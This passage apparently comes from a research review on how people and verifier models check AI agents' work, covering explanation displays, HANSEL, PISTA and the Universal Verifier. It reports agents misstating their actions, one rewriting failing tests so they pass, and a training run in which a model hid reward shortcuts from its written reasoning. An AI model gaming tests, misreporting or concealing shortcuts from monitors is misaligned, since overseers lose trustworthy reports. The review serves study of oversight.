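*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who had little chance of checking an answer themselves. The participants had finished high school and judged answers to very hard entrance exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

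| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's figures don't support its abstract's claim that reasoning traces made people accept more answers whether or not they were right. Compared with people shown no explanation, those who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and almost the same share of wrong ones, so the reasoning helped them overall. The claim better describes the effect of the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both. Showing arguments for and against was the most promising approach, because it raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. However,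 each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the reduction compared with showing no explanation amounts to around seven judgments.

People in the study also accepted more answers, but judged them less accurately, when they found the full reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they didn't find the reasoning helpful. Palod and colleagues suspect that the reasoning persuades people because it resembles how a human expert works through a problem.

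The format of the steps may matter too. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people a model's reasoning in six formats and planted a single error in some of the examples. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located the error 95.5% of the time. When the model set out a plan and then followed it, the rate was 57.1%, and people also reported more errors that weren't there. Yet the plan was the most popular format, with 26% of the votes to 22% for the plain steps.

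This resembles the trouble people had with the flowchart, but it doesn't mean that structure always gets in the way. A format that divided the problem into smaller questions reached 90.5%, although it also produced the most false alarms. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, and the formats differed in wording as well as structure. Lim and colleagues used problems with about four steps, while an agent's run may have hundreds. Plain steps would be much harder to read at that length.

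A computer simulation challenges the explanation that people don't check AI's work because checking takes too much effort. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who are influenced by whether others check their AI's work. Reducing the effort of checking wasn't enough to prevent overreliance, because users still copied those who didn't check. Making the checking visible to others worked better. No people took part, and the result depends on how strongly the simulated users copy one another. Still, most experiments leave out this social influence because they test people one at a time, while employees can see whether their colleagues open the sources.

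Checks that take little effort also do little to reveal missing steps. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on flawed chains of reasoning and found that omitted steps were the hardest errors to detect. People also tended to trust flawed reasoning when they agreed with the answer.

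## Do better displays of the agent's work help people find errors?

In tests from 2026, new displays usually made checking faster or easier and left people more confident, but none clearly helped people catch more of an agent's wrong answers.

### A checklist linked to the trace

Of the three hand-made displays, people caught the most errors with the list of requirements and assumptions, but the list did not let them see the agent's process. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore combined the list and the full trace in one interface and tested it in a third study. The 12 participants worked at a large technology firm and had not taken part in the earlier studies.

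Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red X if something contradicted it. Icons beside each requirement linked to the evidence for it, which could be screenshots, text or code. Clicking an icon scrolled the trace to that evidence and highlighted the relevant words, and another icon opened the website. The comparison display was the ordinary Magentic-UI trace, with the same text and screenshots but no list or highlights.

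Each participant judged eight finished runs, four with each display, and half of the agent's answers were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5, a newer model than in the earlier studies. Participants had about five minutes per run and could use a web browser freely. They said whether the result was correct, then rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

They judged 72.9% of the runs correctly with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new interface. The paper doesn't give separate counts for right and wrong answers, so the counts in this table are a reconstruction that fits all its published averages. For example, people who rejected a wrong answer with the ordinary trace had an average confidence of 3.54, which fits 13 ratings adding up to 46. Those who accepted one averaged 3.64, which fits 11 ratings adding up to 40.

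| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

If this reconstruction is right, people caught the same number of errors with each display. Accuracy was lower with the ordinary trace only because people rejected two correct answers, and their confidence in those two rejections averaged just 1.5 out of 7.

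The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so rechecking the answers they felt unsure about would have caught some of their mistakes. With the new interface this difference disappeared, so they could no longer use their doubts to decide which answers to recheck.

These results are uncertain. The researchers report differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides a difference by the typical spread between individual answers, and they count 0.8 as large. People's confidence when they wrongly accepted the agent's work rose by 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.88, so the effect could be very large or almost nothing.

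The paper's abstract also reports that the new interface reduced the time people spent finding errors. The average fell from 271 seconds to 230, but the interval for that effect (-1.54 to 0.12) includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that people found errors faster. Both intervals may also be too narrow, because they seem to be calculated as if each judgment were independent, even though one person could contribute two.

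The study also cannot show that the interface makes no difference to catching errors. The reconstructed difference is zero, but with 24 wrong answers per display, its rough 95% interval runs from about −28 to +28 percentage points.

Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this evened out the results, which may have hidden a benefit of the interface. Several participants said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. The interface also took time to learn, and five participants still found the amount to check overwhelming. One predicted that with so many requirements they would check only some of them.

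### Showing only the pages that matter

HANSEL (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) is a system that shortens long traces by leaving out most of the material. To find out how much of a trace a person needs, Zhang, Hwang and Nam examined 96 runs by web agents. Two researchers marked every step that someone would need to verify the answer, such as choosing a filter or reading a price.

The average run had 12.3 steps, but only about a quarter of them (3.1) were needed. In the other steps, the agent loaded home pages, scrolled, ran into login screens, repeated failed actions or followed searches that it later gave up. The agents visited an average of 5.2 pages per run, and 2.2 of those contained something a checker would need.

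HANSEL selects these pages automatically after the run. It first converts the agent's log into a list of steps, each with what the agent observed, its reasoning, its action and the web address. It then groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page. A language model, GPT-5.4, receives the user's request, the agent's answer and all the pages. The model picks out the pages the answer depends on and the relevant passages or settings on each.

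The software then opens the chosen pages as live websites and repeats the agent's typing, clicking and scrolling. This restores the agent's filters and search terms, which an ordinary link often loses. The software shows the important parts in red.

In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It correctly ticked the student filter and sorted by price, but searched in Highland Park, a different city. With HANSEL, the user sees the wrong location highlighted on the page and can change it there. The other settings stay in place, so the correct list appears without a new search.

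HANSEL selected 227 pages, of which a checker needed about 182, a precision of 80.2%. It missed about 29 of the 211 needed pages, giving a recall of 86.3%. Of 532 passages, 446 were valid. Some of the invalid ones weren't visible on the page because the model had taken them from reasoning text.

Recall here covers only pages that the agent opened, so even a display with perfect recall would not reveal errors of omission. HANSEL can also hide a reason for doubt, because its model has instructions to drop blocked pages and abandoned plans. Suppose the aquarium's official site blocks the agent, which then takes the ticket price from a travel blog. HANSEL would show the blog but leave out the failed visit, so the user might not realise that the agent had tried a better source first.

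Zhang, Hwang and Nam tested HANSEL with 14 people from a university, eight of whom had never used an agent. Everyone did four tasks with HANSEL and four with a standard display that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both displays included the step-by-step record. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the right answer, which is harder than rejecting a wrong one.

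HANSEL cut the average time on tasks that people got right from 168 seconds to 130, a statistically significant difference. Participants also reported less effort. With the standard display, they often opened a browser and repeated the agent's searches and filters by hand. They finished half of their correct tasks without leaving the interface when they used HANSEL, compared with two out of 42 with the standard display.

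Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Accuracy also rose, from 75.0% to 82.1%, but that difference was not significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, people submitted the right one 60.7% of the time with the standard display and 67.9% with HANSEL. Those percentages are consistent with 17 and 19 out of 28.

The paper doesn't separate people's confidence in right answers from their confidence in wrong ones, so some of the increase may have been justified. But Zhang, Hwang and Nam noticed that some participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted the answer without checking whether those actions were correct.

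One task was a version of the annual-pass request for the Seattle Children's Museum. This version specified that the family lived in Washington State, so the agent didn't have to assume where they lived.

### How many people a test would need

Two extra corrections out of 28 could easily be due to chance. If the judgments are independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 18 percentage points worse with HANSEL to 32 points better.

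A standard formula gives the number of judgments that a study needs for each display:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates with the two displays. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of reaching that threshold if the difference is real. With rates of 17/28 and 19/28, the formula gives about 700 judgments of wrong answers per display.

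Each participant in the HANSEL study judged two wrong answers with each display. At that rate, the researchers would need about 350 people instead of 14. The exact number would depend on the design, since one person's judgments tend to resemble one another and comparing people with themselves can make a test more sensitive.

A study with 28 judgments per display can reliably detect only a very large improvement, such as a rise from 61% to about 91%. It will usually miss an increase of seven points, which would still be valuable to a company whose staff check thousands of results a month. Tests of this size are useful for discovering why a display confuses people.

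The choice of errors also adds uncertainty to comparisons between displays. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed one silent defect 8% of the time and another 75% of the time. If two displays are tested with different errors, the choice of errors can easily affect the results more than the displays do. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues balanced the tasks across its displays for this reason, and Zhang, Hwang and Nam swapped the displays between two groups of people who did the same eight tasks.

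### Letting people inspect and change each step

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should take part in the agent's work instead of reviewing it at the end. Spreadsheets are a good test because cells show results and hide the formulas behind them. An agent can fill a column with plausible numbers from a faulty formula, and the user has to click on individual cells to find the error.

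Their system, PISTA, works inside Microsoft Excel. It pauses whenever the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that later steps depend on. The user sees the formula, the cells it reads, the cells it fills and a short explanation. If a lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user can check one formula instead of 500 highlighted numbers.

The user can then ask a question about the step or change it. When later steps depend on the change, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version, so the user can compare the two. Before the work starts, PISTA also lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values.

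Sixteen people tried PISTA and a plain version of the same agent. The plain version made all its changes at once and wrote a summary. People completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% with the plain agent. They noticed an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 with the plain agent. The count includes problems the tool pointed out, and some sessions may have had more problems to find than others.

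PISTA did help people understand the work. Participants' explanations of what the agent had done and why averaged 4.38 relevant points with PISTA and 2.94 with the plain agent. Participants also wrote shorter corrections, averaging 13 words instead of 28, because they could point to the step they wanted to change. Understanding a formula is useful to someone who has to defend a budget or reuse the spreadsheet later, even if it doesn't raise their score on a short test.

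One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Sabouri and colleagues present this kind of trust as earned by taking part. It could also be overreliance. Success rates were nearly equal, so there is no sign that better results justified the extra trust.

The researchers conclude that oversight requires people to take part in decisions as they happen, rather than review them better afterwards. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because the plain agent offered only a summary at the end. To compare the two approaches, they would have to test PISTA against a good display of the finished work, such as one that listed every formula with its sources.

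In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) present a system that lets developers inspect a coding agent's plan before the work starts. The plan is an editable document in which developers can challenge an assumption, comment on one part or add a test that the finished software must pass. The researchers compared the system with the planning modes of two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

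The 16 developers in that study spent longer reviewing with Waypoint. More of their changes were about what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer were about how the plan was presented. They also felt more in control and more ready to accept the work. Being more ready to accept it is an improvement only if the plans were better or the developers had been too suspicious before.

The researchers' earlier interviews with ten practitioners show why careful review may not last. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said an agent's repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes." A new display may get more attention in an hour-long study than it would after six months of daily use.

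### What the designs share

All of these systems give people fewer things to inspect. HANSEL reduced an average of 5.2 visited pages to 2.4, and PISTA groups many small operations into one step. This saves time if the selection is good, but people have to trust whatever made the selection.

They also connect each part of the agent's work to something the user can examine, which should help with slips like the breakfast price in the hotel example. In the HANSEL study, ten of 14 participants said the highlights directed them to the relevant evidence, and one who spoke English as a second language said the highlights reduced the amount of text to read.

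Some designs also mark what the agent did not find. The yellow question mark in the third study distinguished "the agent found nothing about this" from "the agent found that this is false", and people need to respond differently to each. In the earlier comparison of three designs, one participant ranked the list highest because it "showed what it seemed to be unable to find". The flowchart and the citations had given this person an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any."

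HANSEL can reveal missing evidence without a special symbol. When asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to the Mummers Museum in Philadelphia, one agent answered from what its model had learned in training, without opening a page to support the answer. HANSEL would have no evidence to display in this case, and an empty screen is hard to overlook. But the display would look complete if an agent consulted three pages when it should have consulted four.

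None of these experiments tested the features separately. If HANSEL saves time, the reason could be fewer pages, the restored filters or the red highlights, so a designer who copies only the highlights may not get the same benefit.

### Evidence or a verdict

In a larger experiment, *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. The displays differed only in what accompanied the facts. One group saw the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to a conventional search method that compares words, and the third saw a language model's explanation.

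The paper gives averages for speed, acceptance and accuracy. The last column in this table is an estimate from those averages.

| Shown with the answer | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

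The estimate for the explanations comes from overall accuracy and the acceptance rate. Let *h* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *d* the share of wrong answers that they caught. Overall accuracy is then 0.7*h* + 0.3*d*, and the acceptance rate is 0.7*h* + 0.3(1 − *d*). Subtracting the acceptance rate from accuracy gives 0.3(2*d* − 1). This equals 0.808 − 0.865, so *d* is about 0.40.

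People who saw explanations caught roughly half as many errors as people who saw paragraphs, but the groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The explanations also made people accept almost every right answer, which offset the errors they missed. All three groups were about equally confident, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5.

Irons and colleagues relate this to older research on automation. Automating the search for information usually helps people, but automating the decision risks making them stop thinking about it. The paragraphs only made the relevant text easier to find, while the explanations also gave people a conclusion.

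The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, and explanations that weighed the evidence might have done less harm. The participants were also judging short facts from articles written for the public, and they had no stake in the results. For list or summary answers, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations. The paragraphs may also have left out details that such answers needed, though the difference there was not statistically significant.

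This is still the best evidence here that the choice of display can change how many errors people catch. Each group made about 240 judgments of wrong answers, and the difference between the groups was very large. The result suggests that designers of agent displays should link to sources first and be careful about adding conclusions.

### Do green check marks cause false confidence?

In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a green check mark could be wrong, because the researchers again followed the agent's own account when they added the marks. One participant said the check mark made the system seem "100% confident". Another accepted results because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

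Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks contributed to the higher confidence. This is plausible, but they also changed many other things, including the highlights, links and list of assumptions. Confidence also rose with HANSEL, which has no check marks. People may become more confident whenever evidence is easy to see or checking feels easier.

In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants could hand over their code only after it passed a set of automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. One explained that when the tests and checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

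Everyone in that experiment worked with the automatic checks, so it doesn't prove that the passing result caused their confidence. But it does show that people can be very sure of faulty work even after they are warned that the checks are incomplete.

A simple experiment could test directly whether green marks cause false confidence. Researchers would give three groups the same list of requirements and the same links, but vary the marks. One group would see green, yellow and red marks, another would see marks only on requirements that the agent had not met or could not confirm, and the third would see none. If green marks cause false confidence, the first group should be more confident than the others in the wrong answers they accept. The researchers would also need to count the errors each group caught, since lower confidence alone is not an improvement.

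The wording of a mark might also matter. If nobody has compared the agent's report with the page, "The agent reports that it applied the Friday filter" is a more accurate label than a green tick beside "Friday". Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI system's cautious wording, such as saying it wasn't sure, reduced trust and made people more accurate. None of the studies of agent displays described here tested such labels.

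### Which remedies researchers have tested

Most tested remedies come from research on AI advice, where a person receives one answer and decides whether to use it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes the experiment in which less overreliance did not mean better judgment. The 400 participants solved logic problems or estimated numbers in pictures. They saw a permanent warning about relying on the AI, highlights on uncertain words, or advice that implied the answer without stating it. In some conditions, people became more confident after deciding badly whether to rely on the AI.

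Cognitive forcing functions are the obstacles that reduced overreliance in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. They come from medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or have to consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026). They don't work everywhere. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three of them failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people's judgments about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The functions were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

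Research on displays for ordinary chatbots is more encouraging. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) lists several tested aids, including warnings and an interface that takes people from a warning to verification and then to an audit. These often improved people's speed, their opinion of the system or the share of errors they found. The paper also notes that researchers know little about why and how everyday users check AI output. An aid that works for a paragraph of text may be less useful for an agent's run across ten websites.

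Dissanayake and colleagues' records suggest that a display could help most with deciding what evidence to look for, because participants were much worse at this than at interpreting the right evidence once they had it. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did some checking beyond the required automatic checks, but in 23 of those 65 they ran only general checks. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and they recognised the problem in 30 of them.

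This supports displays that point to a specific risk. For a billing program, "Nobody has tested a refund" is more useful than "Please check the code carefully". In that experiment, one defect made the program ignore refunds, and testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that systems highlight untested requirements and explain what a passing check shows, but they have not tested either idea.

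A display for finished agent runs could combine such prompts with a small obstacle by hiding the agent's assessment until the user has made their own. It could show the two or three requirements most likely to be wrong, open the relevant evidence for each and ask the user whether that evidence is good enough. This would take longer than glancing at a row of green ticks. It could also draw attention away from errors the system had not considered, so researchers should include some of those errors when they test the display.

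## Can the agent's own report, or another model's verdict, replace a person's check?

An agent's report can be wrong about facts that anyone could check on the screen. In the failed pizza order from the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the log listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held two. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people review five tasks done by existing agents. In a travel task, one step read "click July 4th," but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. Mismatches between the listed and executed actions were the most frequent agent error in the study.

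A step's description may record only what the model attempted, because other software carries out the action. If a click lands on the wrong date, or a shop's website fails to add fries to an order, the description stays the same unless the model detects the problem in the next screenshot.

### What a report can get wrong

A report can also give the wrong reason for an action. Suppose an agent writes that it chose a flight because it was the cheapest, when it took the first one on the list. If the first flight happened to be the cheapest, everything on the screen would match the report. The report might also omit that the airline's own website never loaded.

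A person can compare an action the agent reports with a screenshot, but has nothing to compare when the report leaves something out. To test a reported reason, such as that the agent chose a flight because it was the cheapest, someone has to run the task again with the flights in a different order and see whether the agent still picks the cheapest.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that compares agents' statements with the screenshots from their runs. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the research abstract the agent had open gave 2.8%. Across three benchmarks, the system found an average of 0.40 to 0.50 contradicted or unsupported statements per run for GPT-5 and 0.82 to 1.08 for Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Some runs contained several,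 so these figures are not the share of runs affected.

Both models are now old. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But cheating is different from misreporting. An agent can take a forbidden shortcut and admit it, or follow the rules and still report that a test passed when it never ran. To measure how far users can trust a model's report that a task is done, testers would have to collect unfinished tasks and count how many the model reports as complete.

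### Why written reasoning can be unfaithful

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text influences what they do next because they read it as they continue. But it may leave out some of what influenced the action, since much of the model's computation is never written out. Models also learn to explain themselves from human writing, which is full of sensible reasons for doing things.

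An agent's reason for a choice can sound sensible and still be false. In the museum website tasks, for example, an agent that used visitor prices at the aquarium might explain that the user never mentioned living in Washington. That would be true and sound like a good reason. But the user hadn't mentioned it in the Children's Museum task either, and there the agent assumed that the family were residents, so the missing information can't explain both choices.

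Researchers test faithfulness by adding something to the input that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*) gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*) added hints about the answer to questions for models trained to reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

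Those models are out of date, but in October 2026 Google described how training can still make a model's reasoning differ from its behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by making a test pass without fixing the fault.

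Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results of a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

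If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the model took roughly 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Its reasoning left out about 11 of the first 100 and about 46 of the later 126, so the number it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating less.

Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. This policy removes one source of pressure, but others may remain. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues from an analysis of incentives that rewarding results can favour motivated reasoning even when nothing grades the reasoning. Models may also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*,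 notes that Gemini models generally score higher on this than OpenAI's.

Reading an agent's reasoning is still worthwhile. Even at the end of Google's run, the reasoning mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts. If it includes a plan to skip the tests, the user has good reason to reject the work, but the absence of such a plan is a much weaker reason to accept it.

### Which evidence depends least on the agent's words

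The table ranks the evidence a user may have, starting with what depends least on the agent's own account.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Final state of the world | The shop, calendar or computer the agent acted on | It may be right by luck, or right only in the place the user looks |
| File differences | Software that compares the files before and after | They show every change except the one the agent should have made |
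| Test results | Software, though the agent may have written the tests | The tests may not cover the defect |
| Screenshots | Software that captures the screen during the run | They show only what the agent opened |
| Summaries and reasoning | The agent's model | They can misstate actions and reasons, or leave them out |

The final state comes first because the agent's description can't change it. For example, a shopping cart that holds two items still holds two if the agent's log lists a different number. But a user can look in the wrong place, such as a settings page that shows a change the system never saved.

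An agent can also damage its work while checking it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to set up a system for publishing websites. After receiving a message to recheck its work, it published test content to the live branches and left it there, so it failed the task. Another agent deleted a repository to prepare for a further test and lost a component it had set up correctly.

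Test results rank lower because they depend on who wrote the tests. In the same research, an agent had to write a pattern that finds dates in log entries containing an internet address. Some of its tests failed, and the agent decided that the expected results were wrong. It changed the tests, and all 39 then passed, but the independent grader still rejected the pattern. An agent that misunderstands a task will usually write tests with the same misunderstanding.

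Tests can also check something easier than the requirement. One agent, asked to speed up a database query, confirmed the new version gave the same output but overlooked the required running time. Its test result was accurate, and would have reassured anyone who didn't ask what the test covered.

Screenshots settle cases like the July date, but they can't show a page that the agent never visited. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a request for the highest-ranked ice hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference. If the agent opens only the Central Division table, its screenshot can be accurate but incomplete, because the conference also includes the Pacific Division.

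The agent's summary is the least independent evidence, but it often helps the user find what to check in the other evidence. The final state doesn't show which sources the agent used, so to check those the user needs the screenshots or the summary, even if they are weak evidence.

### How a verifier model scores a run

A verifier model is a second AI system that reads the request and the record of a run, then judges the work. The one built by Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase, is called the Universal Verifier. It works through a run in seven steps:

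1. A language model writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. It sees only the request, because an earlier version that wrote and scored the criteria together tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the system keeps the best few for every criterion.
3. A model records what those screenshots reveal. Criteria that turn out not to apply drop out of the score.
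4. The system scores the work once from the text of the agent's actions and again with the screenshots. If the text and the screenshots conflict, the screenshots take precedence.
5. A separate pass looks for side effects. One agent had to compare delivery options for a car part and also put the part in the shopping cart.
6. The verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
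7. It lists the errors and the step at which each one occurred.

A typical run with 47 screenshots needed 65 calls to language models. Most of them went on reading the screenshots.

A model's verdict depends heavily on the rubric it uses. In one task, an agent was asked to find a live music event in Nashville, then find songs by its artists on Spotify. An older rubric also gave points for ticket information and links, which nobody had asked for, and the agent failed with five points out of nine. The improved rubric dropped these "phantom criteria", and the agent passed with five out of six. Rosset and colleagues credit better rubrics with about half of the improvement in agreement with people.

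The process score is the points earned divided by the points available on the criteria that apply. For example, an agent had to find the cost of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi. It earned 2 out of 2 points for running the search, 7 out of 7 for establishing that direct flights existed and 1 out of 4 for reporting the cost. Its score was 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77, just below the 0.8 that the researchers count as a success. If there had been no direct flights, the last criterion would not have applied and the score would have been 9 ÷ 9.

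The verifier scores the outcome separately, as a yes or no. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page gets full marks for process but fails on outcome, because the user still doesn't have the product. With a single score, the verifier would either penalize the agent for the login page or count a purchase that never happened.

### How often verifiers agree with people

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two older ones, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on 140 runs that in-house experts had labelled. They also tested the older verifiers with GPT-5.2, the newer model that their own verifier used. The table covers judgments of outcome. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

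| Verifier | Wrong results accepted | Right results rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, original model | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge, original model | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

With the newer model, the older designs became stricter but not much better at telling right results from wrong ones. The Universal Verifier almost never accepted a wrong result, but it rejected about a third of the right ones. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because its designer improved it over 32 rounds by testing it on these same runs.

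A second set of labels, covering 106 other runs, provides a harder test. At least two people working for Browserbase judged each run. They first gave their own verdicts, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasons and could change their minds. In the paper's main comparison, the kappa between the verifier and people on these runs is 0.58, about the same as between one person and another. The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is based on this comparison.

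But that comparison uses the labels people gave after seeing the verifier's verdict. With the labels they gave beforehand, kappa between the verifier and people was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two people, so on this evidence the verifier does not yet match a second person. It also rejected 62% of the runs that people had independently judged successful.

The people, rather than the verifier, may have been wrong. They changed about one outcome judgment in six after reading the verifier's reasons, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. One person described the agent's search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set every filter correctly, so the person trusted the answer until the verifier identified a cheaper car in the same results. The same person had also accepted a list of services at a UPS location because the services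 sounded normal, although no screenshot showed them.

Those corrections seem sound, but earlier experiments found that people can also defer to a confident explanation. To distinguish sound corrections from deference, researchers could give people some deliberately wrong verdicts with equally fluent reasons. If people changed their minds just as often, the higher agreement would be partly due to overreliance on the verifier.

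The choice of verifier also affects how good an agent appears. On one benchmark, GPT-5 succeeded on 90.6% of tasks according to the benchmark's own verifier and on 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier.

### Why people agree less about process

When two people judged the Browserbase runs independently, their agreement (kappa) was 0.57 on outcome and 0.45 on process. Their agreement on process was 0.36 when they scored it point by point and the researchers converted each score to a pass or fail.

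Judging an outcome mostly means comparing the final result with the request. To judge a process, people also have to decide what the agent could reasonably have done and how much each lapse matters. Suppose a website blocks an agent, which gives up after one attempt. Two people who agree that the user didn't get the answer may still judge the process differently. One may see an obstacle outside the agent's control, while the other may think the agent should have tried again.

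The cutoff between passing and failing accounts for some of the disagreement. Scores of 0.78 and 0.82 are almost the same, but the first is a fail and the second a pass. On average, two people's scores for the same run differed by 0.21, which would have put many pairs of scores on opposite sides of the cutoff.

Reading the verifier's reasons did little to settle these disputes. People disagreed about the process in 29 runs beforehand and 28 afterwards, while disagreements about the outcome fell from 22 to 18. A verifier can point to a cheaper car that someone overlooked, but that person still has to decide how many points to deduct for the oversight.

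### Learning from people's labels

Another approach is to train the verifier on human judgments, as *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) does. A planning model divides a mathematics problem among small agents that each do one job, such as adding or subtracting. People define each job and the criteria for doing it well, and a language model scores the work against these criteria. A simpler statistical model then combines the scores with other signals, including how certain the agent was and where its step comes in the plan, to predict whether a person would say that the step had failed.

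The predictions were right about 88% of the time on average across four sets of problems. Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the scores based on people's criteria. Comparing the same model's repeated answers contributed little, which is another reason not to treat repeated agreement as proof.

The system also ranks whole tasks by their risk of failure, so that someone with little time can start with the riskiest. A ranking may be more useful than a verdict of right or wrong, because it doesn't require the verifier to be correct about every task.

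The choice of labelled steps probably makes the result look better than it is. For the largest set of problems, three people labelled each of 1,975 steps, and Sung and colleagues kept only the 973 on which all three agreed. Steps that people find hard to judge are probably also hard for a verifier. The researchers didn't test whether the system helps anyone check work. Also, a trip or a research report has no fixed list of small jobs for which people could write criteria in advance.

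### Treating the agent's claims as hypotheses

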